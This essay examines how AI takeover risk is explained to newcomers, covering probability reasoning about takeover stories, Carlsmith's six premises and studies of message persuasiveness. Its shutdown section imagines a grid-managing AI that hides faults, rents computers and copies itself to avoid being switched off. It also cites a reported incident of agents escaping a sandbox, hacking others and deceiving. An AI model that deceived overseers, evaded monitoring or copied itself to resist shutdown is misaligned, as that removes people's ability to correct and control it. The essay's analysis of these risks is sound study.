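Comparisons can show a newcomer that AI might overpower people and why it might try, but they leave out the events in between. Many people became curious about those events in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Axios observes that researchers may use such a number to express enormous uncertainty, while other people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of disaster announced by an aircraft maker's head of safety. On either reading, the number doesn't describe what would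 happen.

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether to fill this gap with a story.

### "But how?"

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios because people in policy debates kept asking "But how?" They also published them to make the subject easier to raise. Even if everyone in a meeting privately finds a scenario plausible, the first person to mention it may look strange, and governments are unlikely to act on a danger that nobody will discuss.

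Others answer that people can foresee the outcome without knowing how it will happen, just as they can expect an amateur to lose to a chess master without predicting the moves. *The problem* (2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but argues that this is no reason for optimism because most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for people. Not knowing the details doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one. If someone throws a box of engine parts down the stairs, nobody can predict where each part will land, but the parts won't land as an engine.

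This is a sound point about ignorance, but it needs a reason to think that an AI's goals will be as haphazard as the fallen parts. Developers at least try to train systems towards goals they want. The argument may also fail to address the listener's doubt. Someone who asks "how?" often wonders whether software could do so much physical harm, and a claim about goals doesn't help with that.

Stories also have a credibility problem. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the Sable story a "near-future sci-fi scenario" and the book's argument urgent but poorly developed. Amodei complains that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and thinks they made a backlash inevitable.

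### Why detail makes a story more believable and less likely

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) studied the conjunction rule, a law of probability, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, each one happens. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy.

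In the best-known test, participants read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then ranked eight statements about her by probability. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the statement fit Linda better, but it leaves fewer ways for the statement to be true.

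Training in statistics didn't prevent the mistake. The participants included doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Participants on average ranked the combination as more likely than its less likely part in all 12 comparisons, which covered three levels of training, two fictional characters and two forms of the test.

Detail can also mislead by making something easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median answer was 13.4. Others estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median was 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place.

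The experiment closest to a takeover story took place at a forecasting congress in July 1982. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay, reports that one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The analysts gave the longer story a higher average probability, according to Everyday Statistics' *The Conjunction Fallacy*.

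The analysts' answers may be more reasonable than they look. Each group saw only one statement, and the mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a plausible cause that the first had overlooked. If so, the first group's estimate was too low. Someone reminded of that cause should raise their estimate for a break in relations for any reason, and keep it above their estimate for a break that follows an invasion. Similarly, the Sable story may give newcomers good reason to think a takeover more likely than they did before, but they should still think a takeover by some route more likely than one that involves a stolen model and a pandemic.

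Yudkowsky knew about this problem long before he helped write the Sable story. In *Burdensome Details*, he criticises futurists for adding details they can't support, and asks about one imaginary forecast, "how do you know it will be China?" The same question applies to *AI 2027*. A storyteller can reduce the problem by cutting details. AI in Context dropped Sable's long-term memory from its video for simplicity, which also meant that one fewer thing had to come true.

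Another remedy is to tell several versions of the story. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes how Yudkowsky and Soares do this elsewhere in their book. Their example is Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink keeps people in cages and makes them chat all day. In the second, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills everyone. In the third, it prefers strange strings of text to conversation, and in the fourth, it somehow ends up wanting angry partners. Readers who see people lose in all four versions are less likely to think the argument depends on the cages. But every version assumes that Mink becomes superintelligent and doesn't care about people, so telling several versions can't support those assumptions.

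### Ten steps and four routes

Arithmetic helps explain why a sceptic and a worried person can look at the same stories and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Most people would call every step likely, but the chance of the whole story happening is about 11 per cent (0.8 to the power of 10).

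If there are four independent routes to a takeover and each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 34 per cent. A sceptic therefore can't show that the overall risk is low just by showing that each story is improbable.

Shared causes change both results. Suppose a person judges each of the ten steps separately, but all of them depend on how careless AI companies are. The companies are equally likely to be careless or careful, and each step has a 95 per cent chance if they are careless and a 65 per cent chance if they are careful. Each step still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all ten happen is now about 31 per cent.

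A shared cause has the opposite effect on the four routes. Perhaps each route succeeds if an AI gets past its developer's monitoring and fails if it doesn't. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of getting past, the chance of a takeover by at least one route is also 10 per cent, and adding more routes doesn't raise it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A general argument can also have many steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case into six premises about events before 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

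| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
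| Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct, and Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. He thought he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he tried lower and higher figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent partly "depending on my mood". In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 per cent, but his note gives no new figures for the separate premises.

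The total can double even if a reader's view of alignment stays the same. A reader who now considers the first two premises certain and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures gets 9.9 per cent. Nobody can check such figures against a record of past takeovers. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports.

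The list makes it easier to find where someone disagrees. Someone who thinks governments would act firmly after a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, can accept the first four premises and reject the fifth. But the list shares some of a story's weakness. Carlsmith said that even this general picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

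### Does splitting a claim into stages make it look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination for president, and gave him a 2 per cent chance, but Trump won. Yudkowsky uses this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* as an example of a general mistake. People tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone who splits a claim into enough stages can make it look almost impossible. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that the mistake may be more persuasive to people who have learned about the conjunction fallacy. They know that a long series of stages is improbable, and may not ask whether the probability given to each stage is too low.

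Nate Soares made this objection to Carlsmith's estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* If someone gives each stage a 50 per cent chance, the product is 12.5 per cent for three stages and 1.6 per cent for six. Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5 per cent came mostly from this effect. His own figures for a three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, or 77 per cent in all. He got 69 per cent for the six-premise version, and he took the drop as a sign that the effect had influenced him too.

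Soares also applied the method to survival instead of catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse those numbers. He used them to show that moderate-sounding estimates can produce either a low or a high estimate of risk, depending on which outcome is assumed to require every condition.

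Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require several separate things. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, get hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought it would be absurd not to multiply the probabilities in that case. He recommended splitting an argument where the uncertainties are separate, and adding any cause shared by several premises as a premise too. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might solve an easy alignment problem in less than 20 years.

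Yudkowsky called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defends the method but agrees that people can misuse it.

The number of stages probably explains little of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith's three-premise version, with 65, 35 and 20 per cent, comes to 4.6 per cent, almost the same as his longer one, though he deliberately kept the two consistent. Soares gave 95 per cent to each of the last two premises, where Carlsmith gave 35 and 20. They disagreed about how hard alignment is and how well people would respond to failures, and splitting the argument into stages made this visible. Soares made a good point about shared causes, however. Carlsmith said he was considering a higher figure for his fifth premise, because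 if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, people may be failing to control it in other ways too.

### What people who explain the subject advise

Many people who explain AI risk recommend starting from premises that are more plausible than the conclusion. If newcomers first hear about a machine that redesigns itself in days and kills everyone with microscopic robots, they have to accept two strange claims to reach a third. They can more easily accept that computers react faster than people, store huge amounts of information and can already out-plan the best chess players. Those facts don't prove that a takeover is likely, but a listener who accepts them may be willing to discuss the rest of the argument.

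Carlsmith told Soares that without nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking, "the stories get harder to tell". A storyteller who uses only ordinary means has to explain how an AI would deal with armies and power stations, a problem that a swarm of deadly microscopic machines avoids.

Under the "Mom Test", a proposed standard for extinction stories, the storyteller's mother should find the story believable. Its supporters rule out bioweapons, irresistible persuasion and boiling oceans because a mother who has never thought about engineered diseases, for example, would have to understand that danger as well as AI. Critics reply that disease is a real weakness in human defences, and that British civil servants took it seriously when somebody explained it to them in 2023. Both sides may be right about their own listeners. But the test measures what people already find believable,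 which doesn't affect how likely a danger is.

Another suggestion is to make human greed and haste the first cause. Most people can imagine a company giving an AI too much control because it fears falling behind, so the story doesn't need a machine that suddenly wakes up. This fits many takeover stories well. But it can suggest that wiser executives would be enough to prevent a disaster, when a careful company could still train a system with the wrong goals.

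Some people begin with harmful uses of software that listeners already know about, such as scam emails and fake videos. Moving from these examples to AI takeover is hard. A listener may conclude that the danger comes entirely from criminals and hostile governments, and that the answer is to build a more powerful AI before they do.

*Simpler explanations of AGI risk*, an online guide from the time of GPT-4, offers a plotless template for short conversations. The template compares AGI to a second species and says that nobody yet knows how to make such a machine kind. The guide recommends patience and warns against sounding condescending or pressing for agreement on the spot. One reader adds that people also need to hear what they can do, or they may give up hope.

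The guide also warns against getting "dragged into details", such as what "smarter" means. It suggests answering "Can't we just...?" with "Maybe. But probably not." This advice may keep a conversation friendly, but it explains the argument poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the argument partly because of what "smarter" means, so a newcomer who asks about it has found a point of dispute.

Alexander thinks many people reject the argument for a different reason. If it were true, they would have to change everything, and it isn't obviously true, so they treat it like other speculative disasters and wait. Waiting would have been wise during the overpopulation panic, when governments forcibly sterilised millions of people, but it left the United States unprepared for COVID-19. Alexander suggests that a convincing case might need to explain why AI deserves an exception, which neither telling a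 more vivid story nor repeating the argument would do. This is good advice for persuading listeners who already understand the argument, but not yet for a newcomer who is still asking "how?"

### "We would just switch it off"

A story, a comparison and a plain argument can all answer this objection, and each can leave the listener with a different false belief.

In one story, an electricity company uses an AI to balance its grid, schedule repairs and pay suppliers. The AI saves so much money that over five years the company cuts its control-room staff from 60 to eight. One January, an engineer discovers that the AI has been hiding faults and renting computers in suppliers' names. She wants to switch it off, but her manager points out that eight people can't run the grid by hand and that two million homes would lose their heating. They decide to hire more staff and wait until spring. By April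 a copy of the AI is running on the rented computers, so switching off the one in the control room no longer solves the problem.

The story shows why sensible people might delay, and it doesn't depend on a new weapon. But it can leave the listener believing the danger comes from one badly run company, and that a few more engineers or a mild winter would remove it. Someone who works for an electricity company may also know why this couldn't happen there, and so reject the whole idea.

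A quicker answer is to compare the AI to a computer worm, a program that copies itself between computers. If people switch off any one infected computer, the worm survives on the others. Carlsmith similarly imagines an AI with so many backup copies that removing them all would take an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer.

Comparing an AI to a computer worm takes ten seconds and makes it clear that the AI need not be in one place. But it can leave the listener believing that a powerful AI could hide on any laptop, when the most capable models need many specialised chips, which are much easier to find. The comparison also understates how hard an AI could be to get rid of, because an ordinary worm follows a fixed program, while an AI that plans could change its methods when people try to remove it.

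The general argument is that people can stop a dangerous AI by switching it off only if they notice the problem, agree to act while they can still tolerate the consequences, and switch off every copy. An AI that plans towards a goal has a reason to prevent at least one of these.

The general argument covers both the electricity company and the worm without depending on either. But the listener may wrongly conclude that switching an AI off never works, or that every chatbot is already trying to prevent it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped at once when their runs ended. An AI with a reason to resist may also be unable to, or its training may have taught it to accept being switched off.

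Someone with five minutes could give the plain argument first, then use the electricity company to show what people could lose by acting and the worm to show how they could miss copies. They could also say which details are made up. The listener could then say which of the three conditions people could meet, and why.

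## What do experiments and message tests show about explaining takeover?

Most advice on explaining AI risk comes from people's own conversations. Researchers and campaigners have also tested articles, talks and slogans on volunteers. The results seem to conflict, partly because the tests measured different outcomes.

Suppose someone reads Cotra's analogy of a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. *Understanding* is whether they can explain why a long trial wouldn't expose a schemer. *Belief* is how likely they think an AI takeover is. *Concern* is how much it worries them, and *willingness to act* is whether they would sign a petition or vote differently because of it.

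Understanding the argument for AI takeover and believing that a takeover will happen don't guarantee each other. Narayanan and Kapoor understand the argument well and reject much of it. Someone who expects robots to attack people out of hatred believes in a takeover but has misunderstood why researchers worry about one. A good explanation can leave a listener less convinced, because it helps them see which premise to doubt.

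### How far does one argument move people?

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls that the research group ran in 2024 on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the likelihood again. In the main round, an argument raised the estimate by only 1.3 percentage points on average. About 65 per cent of people kept their estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it.

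One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. One person rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. People's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an argument convinced them, or even whether they noticed what it was about.

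The estimates are also uncertain. Their mean was 24 per cent and their median was 11 per cent, but people gave much lower figures when they chose from buttons that included "under 1 per cent" than when they typed a number or moved a slider. One reader of the results doubted that the typical American really expects a one-in-nine chance of disaster, because the world would look quite different if they did.

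*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change at a Harvard University event in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

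That makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven bands, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. The average rose by much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher band afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. People who knew the least about the subject changed their answers the most.

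| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are easier to align. But the 20 per cent is only two people, and a simpler explanation for the other eight is that they had heard Soares's case before.

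Chance alone would rarely produce 29 moves up and 6 down. The more serious problem is that everyone attended the same event, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from sitting in a room with a confident speaker and a sympathetic audience. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who analysed the results.

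People also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but newcomers had spent about an hour on a question that divides specialists, and nobody checked whether they could now explain the dispute.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reported the most dramatic figure. He gave 100 Americans a short text about AI risk, which they read for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 per cent who were "much more concerned".

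That is about four times the share of people who raised their estimates in the AI Impacts poll, but the two questions were very different. AI Impacts compared two answers from the same person, while Wilson asked people once, after they had read a text full of warnings, how it had affected them. Many could guess which answer he hoped for, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives. He also had no comparison group reading about something else. Still, both results could be accurate. Someone might put the risk at 10 per cent both before and after reading, yet become more concerned because they had only then thought about what a 10 per cent chance of losing everything means.

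### Does it matter which argument or story people hear?

The arguments that raised estimates most in the AI Impacts poll were about ordinary human processes going out of control: people's failure to act in humanity's interests, tools capable of catastrophe, and the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new agents, including the comparison with a second species, did less well. An argument that AI systems are "black boxes" was among the weakest.

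If the eleven groups in the main round were about equal, each argument had around 45 readers, and only about 16 of them changed their estimate. A few people could easily have changed the ranking of the arguments. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy".

Wilson came closest to testing rival framings against one another. He gave four texts to 25 readers each: one about experts' warnings, one about machines that take their goals literally, one with an analogy based on Cotra's child, and one that told a story about gradual loss of control. On his scale for increases in concern, the story averaged 1.88 and the text on literal goals 1.24. But with so few readers, differences at least this large would appear about 18 per cent of the time even if all four texts worked equally well. He treats the result as a reason to run a bigger study.

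In both rankings, accounts in which people lose control through familiar human failings tend to do better. This is plausible, because a newcomer can accept such accounts without believing that a machine could have plans of its own. But neither ranking is strong enough evidence for choosing a story, and a story can be easy to believe because it leaves out the difficult part.

A more careful experiment tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, a worry related to critics' frequent objection that takeover stories read human motives into machines. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid 900 Americans to answer questions before and after reading a packet of articles, and kept the 815 who passed a reading quiz. Most of the packets were neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation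 systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The human-like wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. When they combined the results for both kinds of system, the evidence favoured no difference on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This should reassure anyone who writes that a model "decides" something. It is weaker evidence about stories with a scheming AI, because the experiment changed phrases in calm articles that had no villain. Reading such phrases for years might also have a larger effect than reading them in one sitting.

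A separate group of 97 people read excerpts warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's overall effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change than no change. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The data were inconclusive on whether people's views had changed about loss of control, the topic closest to takeover.

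The result for AI's effect on society is the most reliable, because everyone answered the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions before the reading differed from those after it, and everyone got them in the same order, so a difference between the questions could hide a real change or look like one. The experiment suggests that a frightening text can quickly lower people's opinion of AI, but leaves open whether it convinces them that AI could escape control.

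### What happens when people hear the other side?

In the rounds where AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts found this difference by accident. People often lowered their estimates while saying they had found the argument fairly compelling.

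Someone explaining the subject has reason to mention objections, because readers who have seen them know more about the dispute, though a campaigner might conclude that it's better to leave them out. It isn't irrational to hear both sides and end up less worried, but the result doesn't show that the counterarguments were good. It comes from only 40 people, and AI Impacts did not check whether they had followed either side. Some of them may have become less worried just because a reply existed.

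A reader suggested adding an answer to each counterargument. That is roughly what happened at Harvard, where Kestin raised objections, Soares answered them, and estimates rose. The two results are compatible if whoever speaks last strongly influences people. Researchers could easily test this by giving several groups the same argument, objection and answer, and changing only where the text stops.

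### Do people believe experts, company heads or events?

People who want others to take the risk seriously often begin with a list of worried scientists. In the AI Impacts poll, this was the worst of all the arguments at raising estimates. That may be partly because the argument gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance of extinction that experts see, when at least half of the people in the poll had already given a figure of 11 per cent or more. Someone who started at 20 per cent could understand the argument, trust the experts, and lower their estimate as a result.

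In focus groups, liberals found warnings from the people who build AI fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of research in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. The result above is for the July script, which said participants should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it.

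The full extent of the Hugging Face attack became public before the August round, and Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that people had dismissed as conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

This fits a common complaint about takeover stories, that people are expected to worry about something that has never happened. But the comparison isn't clean, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, and no group heard the old script in August, when the news about AI had changed.

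It is also unclear what people learned from the incident. Engagious summarises it as a model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging in deception", and participants responded with references to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A listener who pictures a machine breaking out to fight humanity may be more concerned than one who knows the agents were taking a test, but less able to say which safeguards would have helped.

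### What would people act on?

Campaigners care most about whether people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make Americans likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

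Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

Forced choices like these are good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly, but they don't show how well any message works on its own. Suppose four messages would persuade 60, 58, 55 and 50 people in a hundred to sign a petition. The last would keep losing in such a test, even though half the people who saw it would sign. One unpopular message can also lower a whole theme's ranking. This happened to the mental health theme because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The theme's other two messages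 were picked as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is hard to campaign on. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, often by clinging to what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic. They also respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives, which is difficult when nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

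These explanations are reasonable, but the message test didn't examine any of them, so its results don't show whether people avoided the existential messages because they feared death or because they found the threat unlikely. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which helped to mobilise Americans against nuclear war. They reply that people could draw on Hiroshima and on memories of the Second World War. If that is right, existential messages are held back more by a lack of examples than by a fear of dying, and they should have become more effective since agents began breaking into other companies' computers. The message test took place nine months before that attack became public.

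In July, people in the Engagious groups backed six proposals against catastrophic risks whether or not they worried about those risks. The measures Engagious lists include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". Conservatives who disliked the general idea of more regulation were more receptive to specific rules.

Both groups of researchers therefore advise starting with problems people already care about. Engagious found that its arguments worked in this order: jobs, children and data centres first, then the Hugging Face attack, then future catastrophes and finally regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and suggest building a movement around everyday concerns that would create political demand for wider measures.

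It might, but a movement gets the laws it asks for. Parents could win laws that keep chatbots from forming romantic relationships with teenagers without affecting what a company does with an unreleased model, such as Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Trippenbach and colleagues also heard in their focus groups that people worried about their jobs rarely connect the worry to politics, and that many think it is up to them to retrain.

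### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think people shouldn't tell takeover stories at all, because the stories draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has called the subject a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI themselves. Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg made similar objections, though Clegg was then a senior executive at Meta, which had its own interest in what regulators worried about.

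Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract ordinary readers from those harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some people read five headlines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, or how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

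People who read the existential headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not become consistently less worried about present harms. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result hinted that existential headlines distract readers from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after an adjustment for the large number of hypotheses. In a larger third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance.

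This is the strongest experiment on any question in this section because it is large, has a control group and repeats its own tests. However, it answers only one version of the objection. A reader can rate two dangers highly at once, but a parliamentary committee with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. These institutions could be distracted even if no newspaper reader became less worried about bias.

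In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) present the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. It does so, the argument goes, because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, turns discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

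Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the talk causes these effects. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply, and could explain the rise in worry as well. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and politicians with nothing to sell. Extra money could also pay for work on both kinds of danger. Swoboda and colleagues are right that critics have not shown the causal link, but their argument doesn't rule it out either. Swoboda's co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. Testing the link would require looking at how legislators and funders used their time and money, which headline experiments can't measure.

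### Which arguments do AI researchers accept?

AI researchers are a useful audience to study because they already know how the systems work. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a small test in which about 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI risk. They rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was. Their favourite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. They gave the lowest ratings to a talk by Carlsmith and the essay with Cotra's child comparison, although both are popular among people already concerned about AI risk.

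The readers' comments help explain this. Readers wanted to hear from AI researchers, disliked philosophical approaches and appeals to fear, and asked for evidence instead of speculation. But the test was weakened by having the same people go through every piece in a set order, knowing who had written each one. Vael Gates, whose talk came second, also helped run the test. One commenter pointed out that the best-liked pieces said less about catastrophe. Researchers may like a gentle introduction because they don't have to accept the part they doubt.

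Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. Each read either one of three warnings, including Stuart Russell's essay on objectives that leave things out, or an ordinary news article that served as a baseline. Readers liked Russell's essay best, but none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

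Opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that someone could always turn it off and that the risks were exaggerated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive towards self-preservation and took catastrophic risks more seriously. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) found a similar dispute in interviews with 57 AI professionals, whose views of AI ranged from an ordinary software tool to a humanlike colleague or companion. A speaker who starts with "the AI wants..." may therefore lose half of an expert audience before reaching the argument.

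Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Only 21 per cent of those surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think people overstate the risks, but the correlation was weak (-0.23) and accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it, rather than the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship.

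Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea. Although few knew the phrase, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI. Many of them had evidently accepted something close to the conclusion without learning its name. Some of those who rejected the conclusion might have been able to explain the argument very well.

Longer interviews give a better idea of which parts of a takeover story researchers find plausible. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Most described a path much like the one in *AI 2027*, in which coding assistants gradually turn into systems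 that do research on their own. They agreed much less about what happens next, and academics were more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive.

The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried most often about the concentration of power and rapid progress behind closed doors. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. These concerns fit a coup by people who control AI at least as well as a takeover by AI. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts or recommendations, so the results can't be generalized to the whole profession. But the interviews suggest that an explanation for researchers could start with automated research, which most of them accept, and then focus on whether the systems doing that research would have goals of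 their own.

### Did anyone check what people had understood?

None of these studies tested whether one framing helped people understand takeover better than another, though several examined related questions.

| Study | What the researchers did about understanding |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Asked "Do you understand this argument?" but did not report the answers |
| Kestin and Soares | Asked how much people had heard about the subject before |
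| Hou and colleagues | Gave a reading quiz, but used it only to exclude people who scored below 7 out of 9 |
| Field | Asked people to rate their own familiarity with technical terms |
| Wilson | Asked only about changes in concern and in support for regulation |
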